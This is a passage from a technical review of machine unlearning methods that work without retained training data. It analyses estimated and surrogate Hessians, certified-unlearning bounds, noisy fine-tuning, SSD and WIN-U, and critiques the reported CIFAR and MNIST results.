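Here n and n_f are the numbers of training and forget examples, and γ limits how fast the second derivative of the loss can change. Guo and colleagues proved this inequality for the exact Hessian. With an estimate X, the retain gradient also contains the term (H_r − X) X^(-1) g_f, which the theorem leaves out. In the small example this term is (2 − 1) × (−4) = −4, which equals the retain gradient at 1.

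For a squared loss the second derivative is constant, so γ = 0. The theorem would then imply perfect unlearning however bad the estimate, as long as X has an inverse. Ahmed and colleagues used a squared loss for their linear classifiers, so the bound in those experiments is zero for every forget set, yet they write that the drop in accuracy with larger forget sets "perfectly matches the bound".

### Results with a linear classifier

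The experiments use a frozen ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet, to extract features from each image, and train a linear classifier on those features. The ResNet never trained on the data to be forgotten, so unlearning only has to change the classifier. If the ResNet had trained on those data too, changing the classifier would not remove their influence on the features.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for random forget sets, in per cent. The runs with forget sets of 5% and 15% appear to have used 500 perturbations.

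| | Test | Retain | Forget | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% forgotten: retrained reference | 73 | 74 | 73 | 49.4 |
| 5% forgotten: estimated Hessian | 73 | 74 | 73 | 49.4 |
| 10% forgotten: retrained reference | 72 | 74 | 72 | 50.0 |
| 10% forgotten: 250 perturbations | 57 | 58 | 57 | 56.2 |
| 10% forgotten: 500 perturbations | 70 | 71 | 68 | 51.4 |
| 10% forgotten: 1,000 perturbations | 72 | 74 | 71 | 49.0 |
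| 15% forgotten: retrained reference | 73 | 75 | 73 | 50.0 |
| 15% forgotten: estimated Hessian | 59 | 60 | 59 | 55.8 |

With 5% forgotten, the unlearned model matches the reference on every measure. On test images, it is two points behind with 10% forgotten and 14 points behind with 15%. In the 10% case, using 1,000 perturbations closes the gap, while using 250 widens it to 15 points.

The number of perturbations matters so much because each one supplies only one equation, and the fit has far fewer equations than unknowns. ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so even the Hessian for a single output of the classifier has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 distinct entries. Requiring X to be positive semi-definite rules out some solutions, but a thousand equations still leave much of X undetermined.

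This may also explain the collapse at 15%. Without a weight penalty, an uncorrected step with the exact forget Hessian would end as far from w as the model that best fits the forget set, but on the opposite side. A squared loss is symmetric about its minimum, so the unlearned model would have the same loss on the full training set as a model trained on the forget set alone. (In the small example, these models are 1 and 9, each with a total loss of 37.) A larger random forget set should therefore do less harm, because a model trained on 7,500 pictures should be better than one trained on 5,000. Accuracy instead fell by 11 points between 10% and 15%, which suggests that the fit was still far from the forget Hessian.

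The good results are also less informative than they look, because removing a random forget set hardly changes a linear classifier. With 10% forgotten, the retrained reference classifies 74% of its own training pictures correctly and 72% of unseen pictures. The original classifier, whose training pictures include the forget set, should do about equally well. It was therefore probably within about two points of the reference on every accuracy in the table before any unlearning. After the step with 500 perturbations, it was four points away on the forget set. Ahmed and colleagues do not report the original classifier's accuracy, which would have shown whether the step brought it any closer to the reference.

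Their comparison with other methods has the same problem. After forgetting 10% of CIFAR-10, their method reached 70% test accuracy. Gradient ascent reached 51.9%, random labels 20.6%, and the method of Cha and colleagues, which trains on adversarially altered forget pictures, 51.5%. JiT, which smooths the model's outputs around each forget picture, reached 52.1%. Leaving the model unchanged would probably have given higher accuracy than any of these methods. Gradient ascent with a short enough step barely changes a model, so its low score shows that its settings were too aggressive for this task, and the same may be true of the others. Membership inference does not separate the methods either, since it scored between 47% and 51.4% on all of them, including the random-label model that had lost most of its accuracy.

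### Mixed-linear networks

To apply the method to a deep network, Ahmed and colleagues use a design from *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2020). It assumes that some of the training data, such as a public collection like ImageNet, will never need to be forgotten. This is the *core data*. The rest is *user data*, which people may ask to have deleted.

Training has two stages. First, an ordinary network f learns its core weights w_c from the core data, with the usual non-convex loss. These weights then stay fixed, and a second set, the user weights u, learns from the user data. The output for a picture x is

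f(x; w_c) + J(x) u,

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, taken at w_c. This is the first-order Taylor approximation of a network with weights w_c + u. It is still a non-linear function of the picture, since J(x) depends on x in a complicated way, but it is linear in u.

With a squared error and a penalty (μ/2)‖u‖², the loss is quadratic in u, and its Hessian on the retain set is

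H_r = Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x) + μI.

This matrix does not depend on u, so the Newton step is exact. An operator can also remove all the user data at once by setting u to zero. The non-convex part of the network remains, but deletion requests never apply to it.

The original method still needs the retained data. Golatkar and colleagues compute the retain gradient on all the retained data, then find the Newton step by gradient descent on a quadratic function, using samples of retained images. They tested the method on a ResNet-50, removing the forget set in ten batches, each 1% of the data. Removing each batch took two or three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining. On several image datasets, the mixed-linear network was about as accurate as a network fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

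Ahmed and colleagues replaced the exact Hessian with their estimate. They linearised the last few layers of a ResNet-18 and trained it on CIFAR-100. The table gives their accuracies in per cent after forgetting random samples of three sizes.

| | 10%: test | 10%: retain | 10%: forget | 15%: test | 15%: retain | 15%: forget | 20%: test | 20%: retain | 20%: forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
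| Retrained reference | 63.7 | 72.0 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 63.3 | 62.2 | 65.7 | 62.6 |
| Exact Hessian | 63.3 | 72.5 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 67.9 | 62.2 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 59.3 |
| Estimated Hessian | 62.8 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 70.1 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 63.2 |

The paper's "performance gap" for these runs is the difference between the last two rows, the exact-Hessian and estimated-Hessian models, so it leaves out any error from the Newton step that would remain even with the exact Hessian. With 20% forgotten, the gap in test accuracy is 0.1 points, but the estimated-Hessian model is 2.2 points below the retrained reference. With 15% forgotten, the figures are 0.5 and 1.7. On the retain set with 20% forgotten, however, the estimated-Hessian model is closer to the reference (4.3 points) than to the exact-Hessian model (6.6 points).

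These results are better evidence of forgetting than those for the linear classifier. With 10% forgotten, the retrained reference is eight points more accurate on the pictures it trained on than on the forget set. A model that had forgotten nothing should be about equally accurate on both sets, but the unlearned model scored 70.1% on the retain set and 61.2% on the forget set. It therefore lost accuracy mainly on the pictures it was supposed to forget, and ended a little below the reference on them. A separate run on CIFAR-10 with 15% forgotten came even closer to the reference, with 93.5% on the retain set and 86.7% on the forget set, compared with 93.6% and 87.7% for the reference.

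The estimated Hessian's contribution is less clear. A gradient ascent step of the right length might have had a similar effect, and Ahmed and colleagues compared their method with gradient ascent only on the linear classifier. A run that replaced X with a multiple of the identity matrix would have tested this. Forgetting 15% of the data lowered the linear classifier's test accuracy by 14 points but the mixed-linear network's by less than two, which is puzzling because the network presumably has many more weights to fit. Ahmed and colleagues do not explain the difference.

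Linearising the network may also lower its accuracy. The mixed-linear ResNet-18 reached about 63% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, while the fully trained ResNet-18 of Bonato and colleagues reached 77.23%. The training procedures differ, so the comparison is rough. Golatkar and colleagues kept accuracy high partly by changing the network's activation functions.

### Where the method depends on convexity

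Ahmed and colleagues point out that their bound on the Hessian does not assume a linear model, but several other steps of the method fail when the loss is non-convex.

The substitution g_r = −g_f requires an exact optimum, which deep networks usually do not reach. In a convex problem, training can reach the optimum but may still stop short of it. With a squared loss, the Newton step should be exact, but when Ahmed and colleagues used the exact Hessian with linear classifiers, test accuracy was below the reference by 6.2 points on CIFAR-100, 4.7 points on a collection of dog breeds, and 6.8 points on Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects. Incomplete training is the most likely cause, though the added noise could also have contributed. The estimated Hessian gave slightly higher test accuracy than the exact one on all three collections, so errors elsewhere in the procedure must have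 been at least as large as any benefit from knowing the true Hessian.

The semi-definite program also assumes that the true Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) found negative eigenvalues in the Hessian of the language model Llama-2 after it had trained on TOFU's fictional authors. For such a model, the constraint excludes the true Hessian, so the program could not recover it even from a perfect measurement of ΔL_r(v).

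The theorem about the unlearned model requires *strong convexity*, meaning that the curvature in every direction is at least some fixed positive amount. Ahmed and colleagues get this from the weight penalty, which adds λ(n − n_f) to every eigenvalue of the retain Hessian, as damping does. When they varied λ with 10% of CIFAR-10 forgotten, test accuracy rose from 70% with no penalty to 72% with λ = 0.001, and forget accuracy rose from 68% to 72%, the same as the reference. The figures with no penalty are the same as their main CIFAR-10 result, so that result seems to come from a setting the theorem doesn't cover.

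A weight penalty can make a deep network's loss convex only if it is large enough to outweigh the most negative curvature. Golatkar and colleagues report that a stronger penalty improves forgetting but lowers accuracy, even for mixed-linear networks.

### The cost of a full Hessian

For a linear classifier with 512 features, the Hessian of one output has 262,144 entries and takes up about a megabyte. The matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its full Hessian has

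(11 × 10⁶)² = 1.21 × 10¹⁴

entries. At four bytes each, that is 484 terabytes. The matrix is symmetric, so storing only half of it would take 242 terabytes, which is still far beyond the memory of any single machine.

Inverting the Hessian would be even harder. Guo and colleagues estimate that forming it takes about d²n operations and inverting it takes about d³. For 11 million weights, d³ is 1.3 × 10²¹, which would take five months at a hundred trillion operations per second. The operator can form the matrix in advance, but has to invert the retained data's Hessian after each deletion request because it depends on which examples remain.

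Estimating the matrix takes computation as well as storage. A symmetric matrix of this size has about 6 × 10¹³ distinct entries, and each perturbation of the weights gives one equation. Unless the Hessian has a simple structure that reduces the number of unknowns, the fit would need tens of trillions of evaluations of the network on the whole forget set. Linearising only the last few layers reduces the problem, but a single large convolution near the end of ResNet-18 has 2.4 million weights, and its Hessian alone would occupy about 22 terabytes. Ahmed and colleagues do not say how they represented the Hessian in their mixed-linear experiments. They acknowledge that storing and inverting a large Hessian is impractical, and leave combining their method with less demanding approximations to future work.

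One of the approximations they suggest is the Hessian-vector product. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) explains that a program can compute Hv without forming H by taking the gradient, multiplying it by a vector v, and differentiating the result. An iterative algorithm can then approximate the Newton step using only these products. Bui and colleagues use them in CuReNUS, which sets the amount of damping automatically, and report that it needs memory for only about two numbers per weight. For a ResNet-18, that is less than 100 megabytes.

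Hessian-vector products avoid the storage problem, but computing them for the retain Hessian requires the retained examples, which CuReNUS uses and Ahmed and colleagues set out to do without. An operator could instead compute products with the forget Hessian, which their fit approaches anyway. But for a mixed-linear network with ten classes, 5,000 forget images give curvature in at most 50,000 of 11 million directions. The remaining directions would need damping, and the forget set provides no information about how much a change in those directions would harm the retained classes.

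Two later methods do not estimate the Hessian from the forget set. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) keeps a random subsample of the retained data, so it needs no stored Hessian but is no longer retain-free. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, computes the Hessian from surrogate data and adds noise according to how much the surrogate differs from the original data.

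## Guarantees without the source data, and what they require of the loss

When a membership inference attack fails, a better one might still succeed. *Certified unlearning* comes with a proof that limits how well any attack can work. The method adds random noise to the weights, and the proof shows that the resulting model has nearly the same probability distribution as a reference model trained without the forget set.

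Let A be the training procedure, D the training set, F the forget set and R the retain set. An unlearning method U is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[U(A(R), ∅) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The reference U(A(R), ∅) is the retrained model after the same method has run on it with nothing to forget, so it contains the same kind of noise.

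The number ε limits how much more likely an outcome can be for one model than for the other, and δ allows for rare exceptions. Suppose an attacker receives one of the two models at random and has to guess which it is. By the definition, the attacker guesses correctly with probability at most (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). With δ = 0, this limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73.1% for ε = 1 and 99.995% for ε = 10. With δ = 1, it is 100% for every ε, because both inequalities then hold for any two models.

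The definition comes from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one record can affect the output of a computation. Most certified methods also borrow its main tool. If the edited weights provably lie within a distance Δ of the retrained ones, the operator adds independent Gaussian noise to each weight, with standard deviation

σ = (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8Δ. The formula holds for ε up to 1, and Zhang and colleagues note that larger values of ε need more noise than the formula gives. The difficult part is proving that Δ is small.

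An unlearning certificate does not guarantee an accurate model. Mu and Klabjan (2024) point out in *Rewind-to-Delete* that training and unlearning would satisfy the definition if both output random weights from the same Gaussian distribution.

### A Newton step with a surrogate Hessian

Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, prove a bound on Δ for an operator who has no retained examples. The operator has the trained model, the forget set, the number n of training examples and a surrogate dataset. The average Hessian on the surrogate data, H̄_s, stands in for the average on the training data. Multiplying it by n and subtracting the forget set's Hessian gives an estimate for the retain set, which the operator uses in the Newton step:

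Ĥ_r = n H̄_s − H_f, and ŵ = w + Ĥ_r^(-1) g_f.

In the earlier example of deleting 9 from 2, 4 and 9, each number's loss has second derivative 1, so any surrogate gives 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 for the retained numbers. The fit that used the forget set alone gave 1. With the correct value of 2, the step ends at 3, the right answer.

If the surrogate dataset is as large as the training set and m examples are to go, the bound is

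Δ = 2γLm²/(α³n²) + 2βmn‖ḡ_f‖·TV/(nα − mβ)².

Here α and β are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss, L limits how fast the loss changes, γ limits how fast its Hessian changes, and ḡ_f is the average gradient on the forget set. TV is the total variation distance between the source and surrogate distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

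The first term is the error of a Newton step with the true Hessian. The second is the error added by using surrogate data. No single example has a Hessian larger than β, so the average Hessians of the two distributions differ by at most 2β·TV. The operator has to add more noise when the surrogate resembles the source less. On dog photographs, Basaran and colleagues calculated a Δ of 0.02 with the source data and between 0.25 and 0.49 with surrogates, so the surrogates required 12 to 25 times as much noise.

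### Estimating the distance from the model

Computing the total variation distance (TV) exactly requires the source distribution, which the operator does not have. Basaran and colleagues replace TV with an upper bound, √(1 − exp(−KL(ν ‖ ρ))), where ν is the surrogate distribution and ρ is the source distribution. They estimate the KL divergence in two parts, one for the labels and one for the inputs.

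For the labels, they train a second classifier on the surrogate data and compare the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the surrogate labels. For the inputs, they need samples from the source, and they get them from the trained model. If f_y(x) is its raw score for class y, they assume that the source distribution is proportional to

Σ_y exp(f_y(x)),

so inputs with high scores count as likely. They start from random inputs and move each one 4,000 times towards higher values of this sum, adding a little noise at every step. A third network learns to distinguish 1,000 such samples from the surrogate data, and its success gives the estimate of the divergence.

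The proof needs an estimated distance at least as large as the true one, but this procedure does not ensure that. Training a classifier determines only the differences between its scores. Adding the same number to every score for an input changes the input's estimated likelihood but not the predicted probabilities, so two equally good classifiers can imply different source distributions. For a linear classifier, the sum does not define a distribution unless the inputs are bounded, because adding it up over all inputs gives infinity. The third network may also fail to detect real differences, which makes the estimated distance too small.

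Basaran and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can weaken the guarantee. They tested it on synthetic data with a known distance, where the correct Δ ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. The average estimate was always within 0.04 of the correct value, but single runs varied widely. In one case the correct value was 0.23 and the estimates were 0.21 ± 0.12. An operator who makes one such estimate has a roughly even chance of adding too little noise.

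### Accuracy and the constants in the bound

For the main experiments, Basaran and colleagues split each image dataset into source and surrogate halves with different class proportions. They trained a linear classifier on features from a ResNet-18 and removed a random 10% of the source data. They also trained small networks with one or two convolutional layers followed by a linear layer. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The linear results come from the most skewed split, and the convolutional results come from a much more even one.

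| | Reference: test | Reference: retain | Reference: forget | Surrogate: test | Surrogate: retain | Surrogate: forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, CIFAR-10 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 76.1 | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Linear, dogs | 73.7 | 87.3 | 75.2 | 72.2 | 85.2 | 73.1 |
| Linear, Caltech-256 | 72.0 | 88.8 | 72.2 | 71.5 | 88.4 | 74.6 |
| One convolution, CIFAR-10 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 80.9 | 77.5 |
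| Two convolutions, CIFAR-10 | 80.3 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 81.1 |

The linear CIFAR-10 result is the closest match, but it is weak evidence of forgetting, as with Ahmed and colleagues' linear classifier. The dog photographs are a better test. In a repeat of that experiment, the original model classified 84.6% of the forget set correctly, the unlearned model 73.6% and the reference 75.6%.

The surrogates in these runs came from the same collections as the source data. A harder test used separate collections of handwritten digits, with USPS as the source and MNIST as the surrogate. Test accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 91.1% for the reference.

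Basaran and colleagues also applied the method to mixed-linear networks, which keep the loss convex. After removing one class of CIFAR-10, the model had 93.5% retain accuracy and 5.1% forget accuracy. With the Hessian of the source data instead of the surrogate, the figures were 93.2% and 4.2%. Some of the class remained in both cases, and the error in the surrogate Hessian can explain only a small part of what remained.

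None of these runs shows that a meaningful guarantee is practical. The default settings were ε = 5,000 and δ = 1, and any algorithm satisfies the definition when δ = 1. Changing to ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would multiply the noise by about 36,000, according to the formula for σ.

Basaran and colleagues also set the constants in the bound by hand, with α = 1.01 and β, γ and L all equal to 1. No loss can have these values, because its smallest curvature would exceed its largest. They argue that such choices leave the theory sound. The theorem does still hold, but it does not show that the noise added in the experiments was enough for those models.

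The value of α matters most because the bound divides by its cube. The weight penalty in these experiments guarantees a curvature of only 0.01. With α = 0.01, the first term of Δ would be 20,000 instead of 0.02. The theorem also would not apply, because it would require the training set to be at least β/α = 100 times as large as the forget set. The experiments removed a tenth of the data, so the training set was only 10 times as large.

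With convolutional layers the loss is non-convex and α does not exist. The accuracies in the last two rows of the table are close to those of the reference, but no certificate covers them.

### Certified methods for non-convex losses

Convexity gives retraining a single target, keeps the Hessian invertible, and limits how far that target can be from the trained weights. Three methods try to do without convexity, but all of them use retained data: Zhang and colleagues' damped Newton step, Mu and Klabjan's Rewind-to-Delete, and the noisy fine-tuning that Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025).

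| | Data used at deletion | Preparation during training | Conditions on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped Newton step | Forget set and a sample of retained examples | A cap on the size of the weights | Gradient and Hessian change at limited rates |
| Rewind-to-Delete | The whole retain set | A saved checkpoint | Gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
| Noisy fine-tuning | Retain set | None | None |

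Zhang and colleagues get the gradient from the forget set, as in the convex case, but estimate the damped Hessian from 1,000 randomly chosen retained examples. Later deletions also need the gradient on the retain set, as does a second Newton step.

Their bound is 2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min), where C is the cap on the length of the weight vector, M limits how fast the Hessian changes, λ is the damping and λ_min is the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue. If λ_min is zero or negative, as it can be when the loss is non-convex, the bound is at least 2C. Any two models that respect the cap are already at most 2C apart, so in that case the proof gives no better guarantee with the Newton step than without it.

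For AllCNN on CIFAR-10, with C = 20, the calculated bound fell from 35,078 without damping to 43.8 at λ = 10,000, while the actual distance to the retrained weights stayed between 26.2 and 26.5. At λ = 10,000 the step is so short that 26.2 must be roughly the original model's distance from the retrained weights, so less damping did not bring the weights any closer to the retrained ones.

The unlearned AllCNN model classified 87.83% of the forget set correctly, compared with 87.97% before unlearning and 82.67% for the reference. However, it took 25 epochs to relearn the forgotten pictures, compared with 17 for the reference, so the two measures give conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues report values of ε from 100 to 5,000 with δ from 0.1 to 1, which give almost no protection. They also set λ_min to zero by hand, which ignores the negative curvature that makes the problem non-convex.

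Rewind-to-Delete does not use the Hessian. The operator trains with ordinary gradient descent for T steps and saves the weights from K steps before the end. To delete data, the operator returns to that checkpoint, takes K steps on the retain set and adds noise. If nobody saved a checkpoint, the operator can reconstruct one by solving for the earlier weights step by step, but this requires the full training set. The proof compares the result with retraining from the same starting weights, so the loss can have many minima.

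The required noise depends on how far training on D and training on R can drift apart before the checkpoint. One step of size η can multiply the gap between two runs by up to 1 + ηβ. For a small forget set, the noise is therefore roughly proportional to

(1 + ηβ)^T − (1 + ηβ)^K.

The noise reaches zero only at K = T, which is full retraining. With ηβ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, repeating the second half of training lowers the noise by less than 1%, and repeating the last nine tenths lowers it by 37%. These figures assume the worst case, which the certificate has to cover, though real runs may drift apart far more slowly.

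Mu and Klabjan tested the method on a ResNet-18 that classified photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female, and removed some of the people. They used a fixed noise level of 0.01 and scored the model on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they repeated the last 74% of training on the retained data, the model scored 0.900 on the forgotten people and 0.953 on test pictures. Full retraining gave 0.946 and 0.984. The method removed more than it should have and lowered accuracy somewhat, even with most of the training repeated.

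Both methods assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate. ResNets use the ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, so their losses do not meet this condition. Koloskova and colleagues remove it. They scale the weights down to length C₀ if they are longer, and then repeat

w → w − η clip(g_r) + noise,

where "clip" shortens the gradient if its length exceeds C₁. After the first scaling, the original model and a model retrained without the forget set are at most 2C₀ apart. Clipping means that each gradient step can widen this gap by at most 2ηC₁, whatever the loss looks like, and the noise gradually hides the gap. After T steps the method is certified if the noise in each step has variance

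σ² = 9 log(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T).

With a learning rate proportional to 1/T, the noise per step shrinks as T grows. The total variance over all steps does not shrink, but training on retained examples between noise additions can repair some of the damage.

### Certificates without retained data

A certificate for a non-convex loss is possible without retained data if accuracy does not matter. Koloskova and colleagues describe a baseline called *output perturbation*, which scales the weights down to a length of at most C₀ and adds enough noise to hide a difference of 2C₀. It needs no data, not even the forget set, but they note that it often performs poorly. For an AllCNN with C₀ = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 194 in every weight, while the entire weight vector has a length of at most 20.

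Another option is to train the model with differential privacy. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained this way already counts as unlearned, so the operator can answer a deletion request without changing the weights. This does not require a convex loss either. But the developer has to train with noise from the start, and *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers the deletion of any single example. The guarantee weakens as the forget set grows.

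Other recent work on certificates keeps the retained data or the convexity assumption. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) builds on noisy fine-tuning and still trains on the retained data. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) uses information from the forget set to speed up training on the retained data, but its proof requires strong convexity. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* shows that an operator with full access to the retained data can add less noise for the same ε and δ, because the noise can depend on the actual dataset instead of the worst possible one. The survey *SoK* (2026) finds that certificates for non-convex losses often assume smooth losses or Hessians with only positive eigenvalues, and that modern networks may violate both assumptions.

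The proof for noisy fine-tuning suggests that an operator could fine-tune on labelled public photographs instead of the retained data and keep the same certificate for any loss, though Koloskova and colleagues do not propose this. The proof requires the clipped gradient to be independent of the forget set, but does not require it to come from the retain set. The retained data serve only to restore accuracy. The photographs and their labels would also have to be independent of the forget set, which rules out pictures generated from the original model and targets copied from its outputs, as in SCAR.

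We don't yet know how much accuracy the model would keep. SCAR kept most of its accuracy, but it added no noise and relied on those outputs. Radić and colleagues prove that no forget-only method with non-trivial utility can meet a single fixed bound of a similar kind on every dataset. Public photographs chosen without regard to the training set add no information about it, so this approach could succeed only where the photographs happen to suit the task.

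## Storing summaries of the training data instead of examples

Basaran and colleagues needed surrogate images because they assumed the training data were already gone. A developer who still has the data can compute the Hessian or other summaries from them, store the results and then delete the data. These methods need no retained data during unlearning, but they need the full training set beforehand, so they cannot help an operator who received only a finished model.

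### One importance score per weight

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, store one number for each weight. Their method, SSD, measures the importance of weight w_i on a dataset D by the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average squared derivative of the loss:

F_i(D) = (1/|D|) Σ (∂ℓ(x, y)/∂w_i)².

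A weight has a high score if small changes to it strongly affect the loss on those examples. The developer computes F_i for the whole training set once and can then discard the data. When a request arrives, the operator computes F_i for the forget set and changes only the weights for which

F_i(forget) > α F_i(all).

SSD multiplies each of these weights by β = min(λ F_i(all)/F_i(forget), 1). Foster and colleagues used α = 10 and λ = 1 for ResNet-18 on the CIFAR collections. With these values, a weight that is 20 times as important for the forget set as for all the data shrinks to a twentieth of its value, while one that is five times as important stays the same. To make ResNet-18 forget the CIFAR-100 class "rocket", SSD changed 1.7% of the weights.

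The method assumes that a network stores the peculiarities of a few examples in specialised weights. It is not designed to reach the weights that retraining would produce, so it needs neither an inverse Hessian nor an exact optimum.

The table gives results in per cent. The "sea" pictures belong to one of the 20 broad groups in CIFAR-100, and the model only has to name the group. The attack figures are for membership inference, and a good method should match the reference.

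| | Retain: reference | Retain: SSD | Forget: original | Forget: reference | Forget: SSD | Attack: original | Attack: reference | Attack: SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket, ResNet-18 | 72.83 | 74.54 | 80.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 93.40 | 1.04 | 2.20 |
| Rocket, vision transformer | 90.07 | 88.90 | 94.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 94.40 | 3.23 | 1.80 |
| Sea, ResNet-18 | 81.30 | 81.72 | 96.27 | 91.47 | 75.35 | 90.80 | 52.09 | 21.80 |
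| Sea, vision transformer | 94.55 | 95.57 | 99.22 | 95.12 | 97.05 | 88.40 | 65.96 | 82.20 |
| 100 random, ResNet-18 | 91.45 | 88.68 | 95.30 | 94.10 | 93.61 | 75.78 | 74.22 | 72.65 |

SSD removed the rocket class almost as well as retraining did. On the sea pictures, it removed too much from ResNet-18 and too little from the transformer, where Foster and colleagues had set α to 25. The random pictures are a weak test because the original model was already within about a point of the reference on them.

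*Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) replaced the Fisher score with the sensitivity of the size of the model's output, so the method needs no labels. *DISCERN* (Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on more networks. The label-free version removed single CIFAR-100 classes from ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with little damage, but it lowered EfficientNetV2-S's accuracy on the retained data from about 85% to 1%.

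The rule also limits the size of the forget set. The score for all the data is an average that includes the forget set, so the score for a forget set that makes up a fraction p of the data can be at most 1/p times the overall score. With α = 10, SSD therefore cannot change any weight once the forget set reaches a tenth of the data. This may explain why, in the same tests of the label-free version, removing five CIFAR-100 classes from ResNet-18 lowered forget accuracy from 79.8% to 32.4%, but removing ten left it almost unchanged at 79.2%.

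### WIN-U and the curvature of the whole training set

The Newton step, w + H_r^(-1) g_f, needs H_r, the full curvature matrix (Hessian) of the retained data. Since the Hessian is a sum over examples, the developer can store the total, H, and later subtract the forget set's share, H_f. *WIN-U* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) builds a retain-free method on this idea, which uses the forget set, the trained model and the stored curvature at deletion time.

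For the forget set's share, WIN-U uses the generalised Gauss-Newton approximation. Let J contain the derivatives of the network's outputs on the forget set with respect to the weights, and let B contain the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The approximation is H_f ≈ JᵀBJ. The Woodbury identity then gives the inverse that the Newton step needs:

(H − JᵀBJ)^(-1) = H^(-1) + H^(-1)Jᵀ (I − B J H^(-1)Jᵀ)^(-1) B J H^(-1).

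The developer can invert H before any request arrives. Each request then requires inverting only one new matrix, which has one row for each output on each forget example. For ten pictures and ten classes, this matrix is 100 by 100, regardless of how many weights the network has. For 5,000 pictures, it is 50,000 by 50,000 and takes up 10 gigabytes.

In the example of deleting 9 from 2, 4 and 9, the stored curvature is 3, and J and B are both 1. The identity gives 1/3 + (1/3)(1 − 1/3)^(-1)(1/3) = 1/2. This is the inverse of 2, the correct curvature for the remaining data, so the step again ends at 3.

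The exact Hessian of a network's loss on one example is

JᵀBJ + Σ_k (∂ℓ/∂z_k) ∇²z_k,

where z_k is the network's k-th output. The second term contains the curvature of the network itself and can be negative. The Gauss-Newton approximation leaves it out. For any change v in the weights, vᵀJᵀBJv = (Jv)ᵀB(Jv), and this cannot be negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and the usual classification loss are. The approximation is therefore positive semi-definite even though the loss is non-convex in the weights.

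Subtraction preserves this property if H is also a Gauss-Newton matrix computed at the same weights, because the difference is then the sum over the retained examples. If H is the exact Hessian or a compressed approximation, the difference can have negative eigenvalues. Compression is hard to avoid because the full matrix is too large to store. McKinney and colleagues use Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC), which replaces each layer's block with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For the large ResNet-18 convolution whose Hessian takes up 22 terabytes, the two matrices need about 86 megabytes. *TensorUnlearn* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) proposes compressing K-FAC further with tensor networks.

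Zhao and colleagues report that WIN-U had the best forgetting and retention of the methods they compared on several image and language benchmarks, and that it was more resistant to relearning. The language benchmarks include TOFU, which uses facts about invented authors, and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge.

### How far the Gauss-Newton approximation replaces convexity

Removing negative curvature stops the Newton step from moving towards a maximum, but it leaves zero eigenvalues, so the operator still needs damping. Damping matters most when the forget set supplies nearly all the curvature in some direction, as a whole class might. Subtracting the forget set's curvature then leaves only the damping in that direction, and the step can become very long.

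Unlearning can go wrong even when the method has the retained data. Bui and colleagues removed random pictures from a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. A damped Newton step left the network with 8.77% accuracy on the retained data, compared with 87.40% for retraining. Inverting only the non-zero eigenvalues left it with 9.83%.

The step also depends on a Taylor expansion around the trained weights and assumes that the total gradient there is zero, so the WIN-U paper describes the method as a local approximation to retraining that is exact for linear models. In a follow-up, *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026), Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail measured the error of a single Newton step on a small network trained on 4,000 MNIST digits by comparing the updated network's raw class scores with those of the retrained reference. The table gives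 the root-mean-square differences.

| | One class: forget | One class: retain | 200 random digits: forget | 200 random digits: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton step | 0.728 | 0.470 | 0.455 | 0.416 |
| Gradient difference | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The Newton step lowered accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.5%, but its outputs on that class were 19 times as far from the reference model's as those of gradient difference, which trains on retained data. The comparison is biased towards gradient difference because the reference was the original model trained further on the retained digits, not a model trained from scratch. Even so, storing the curvature exactly would not remove the Newton step's error, which comes from the local approximation.

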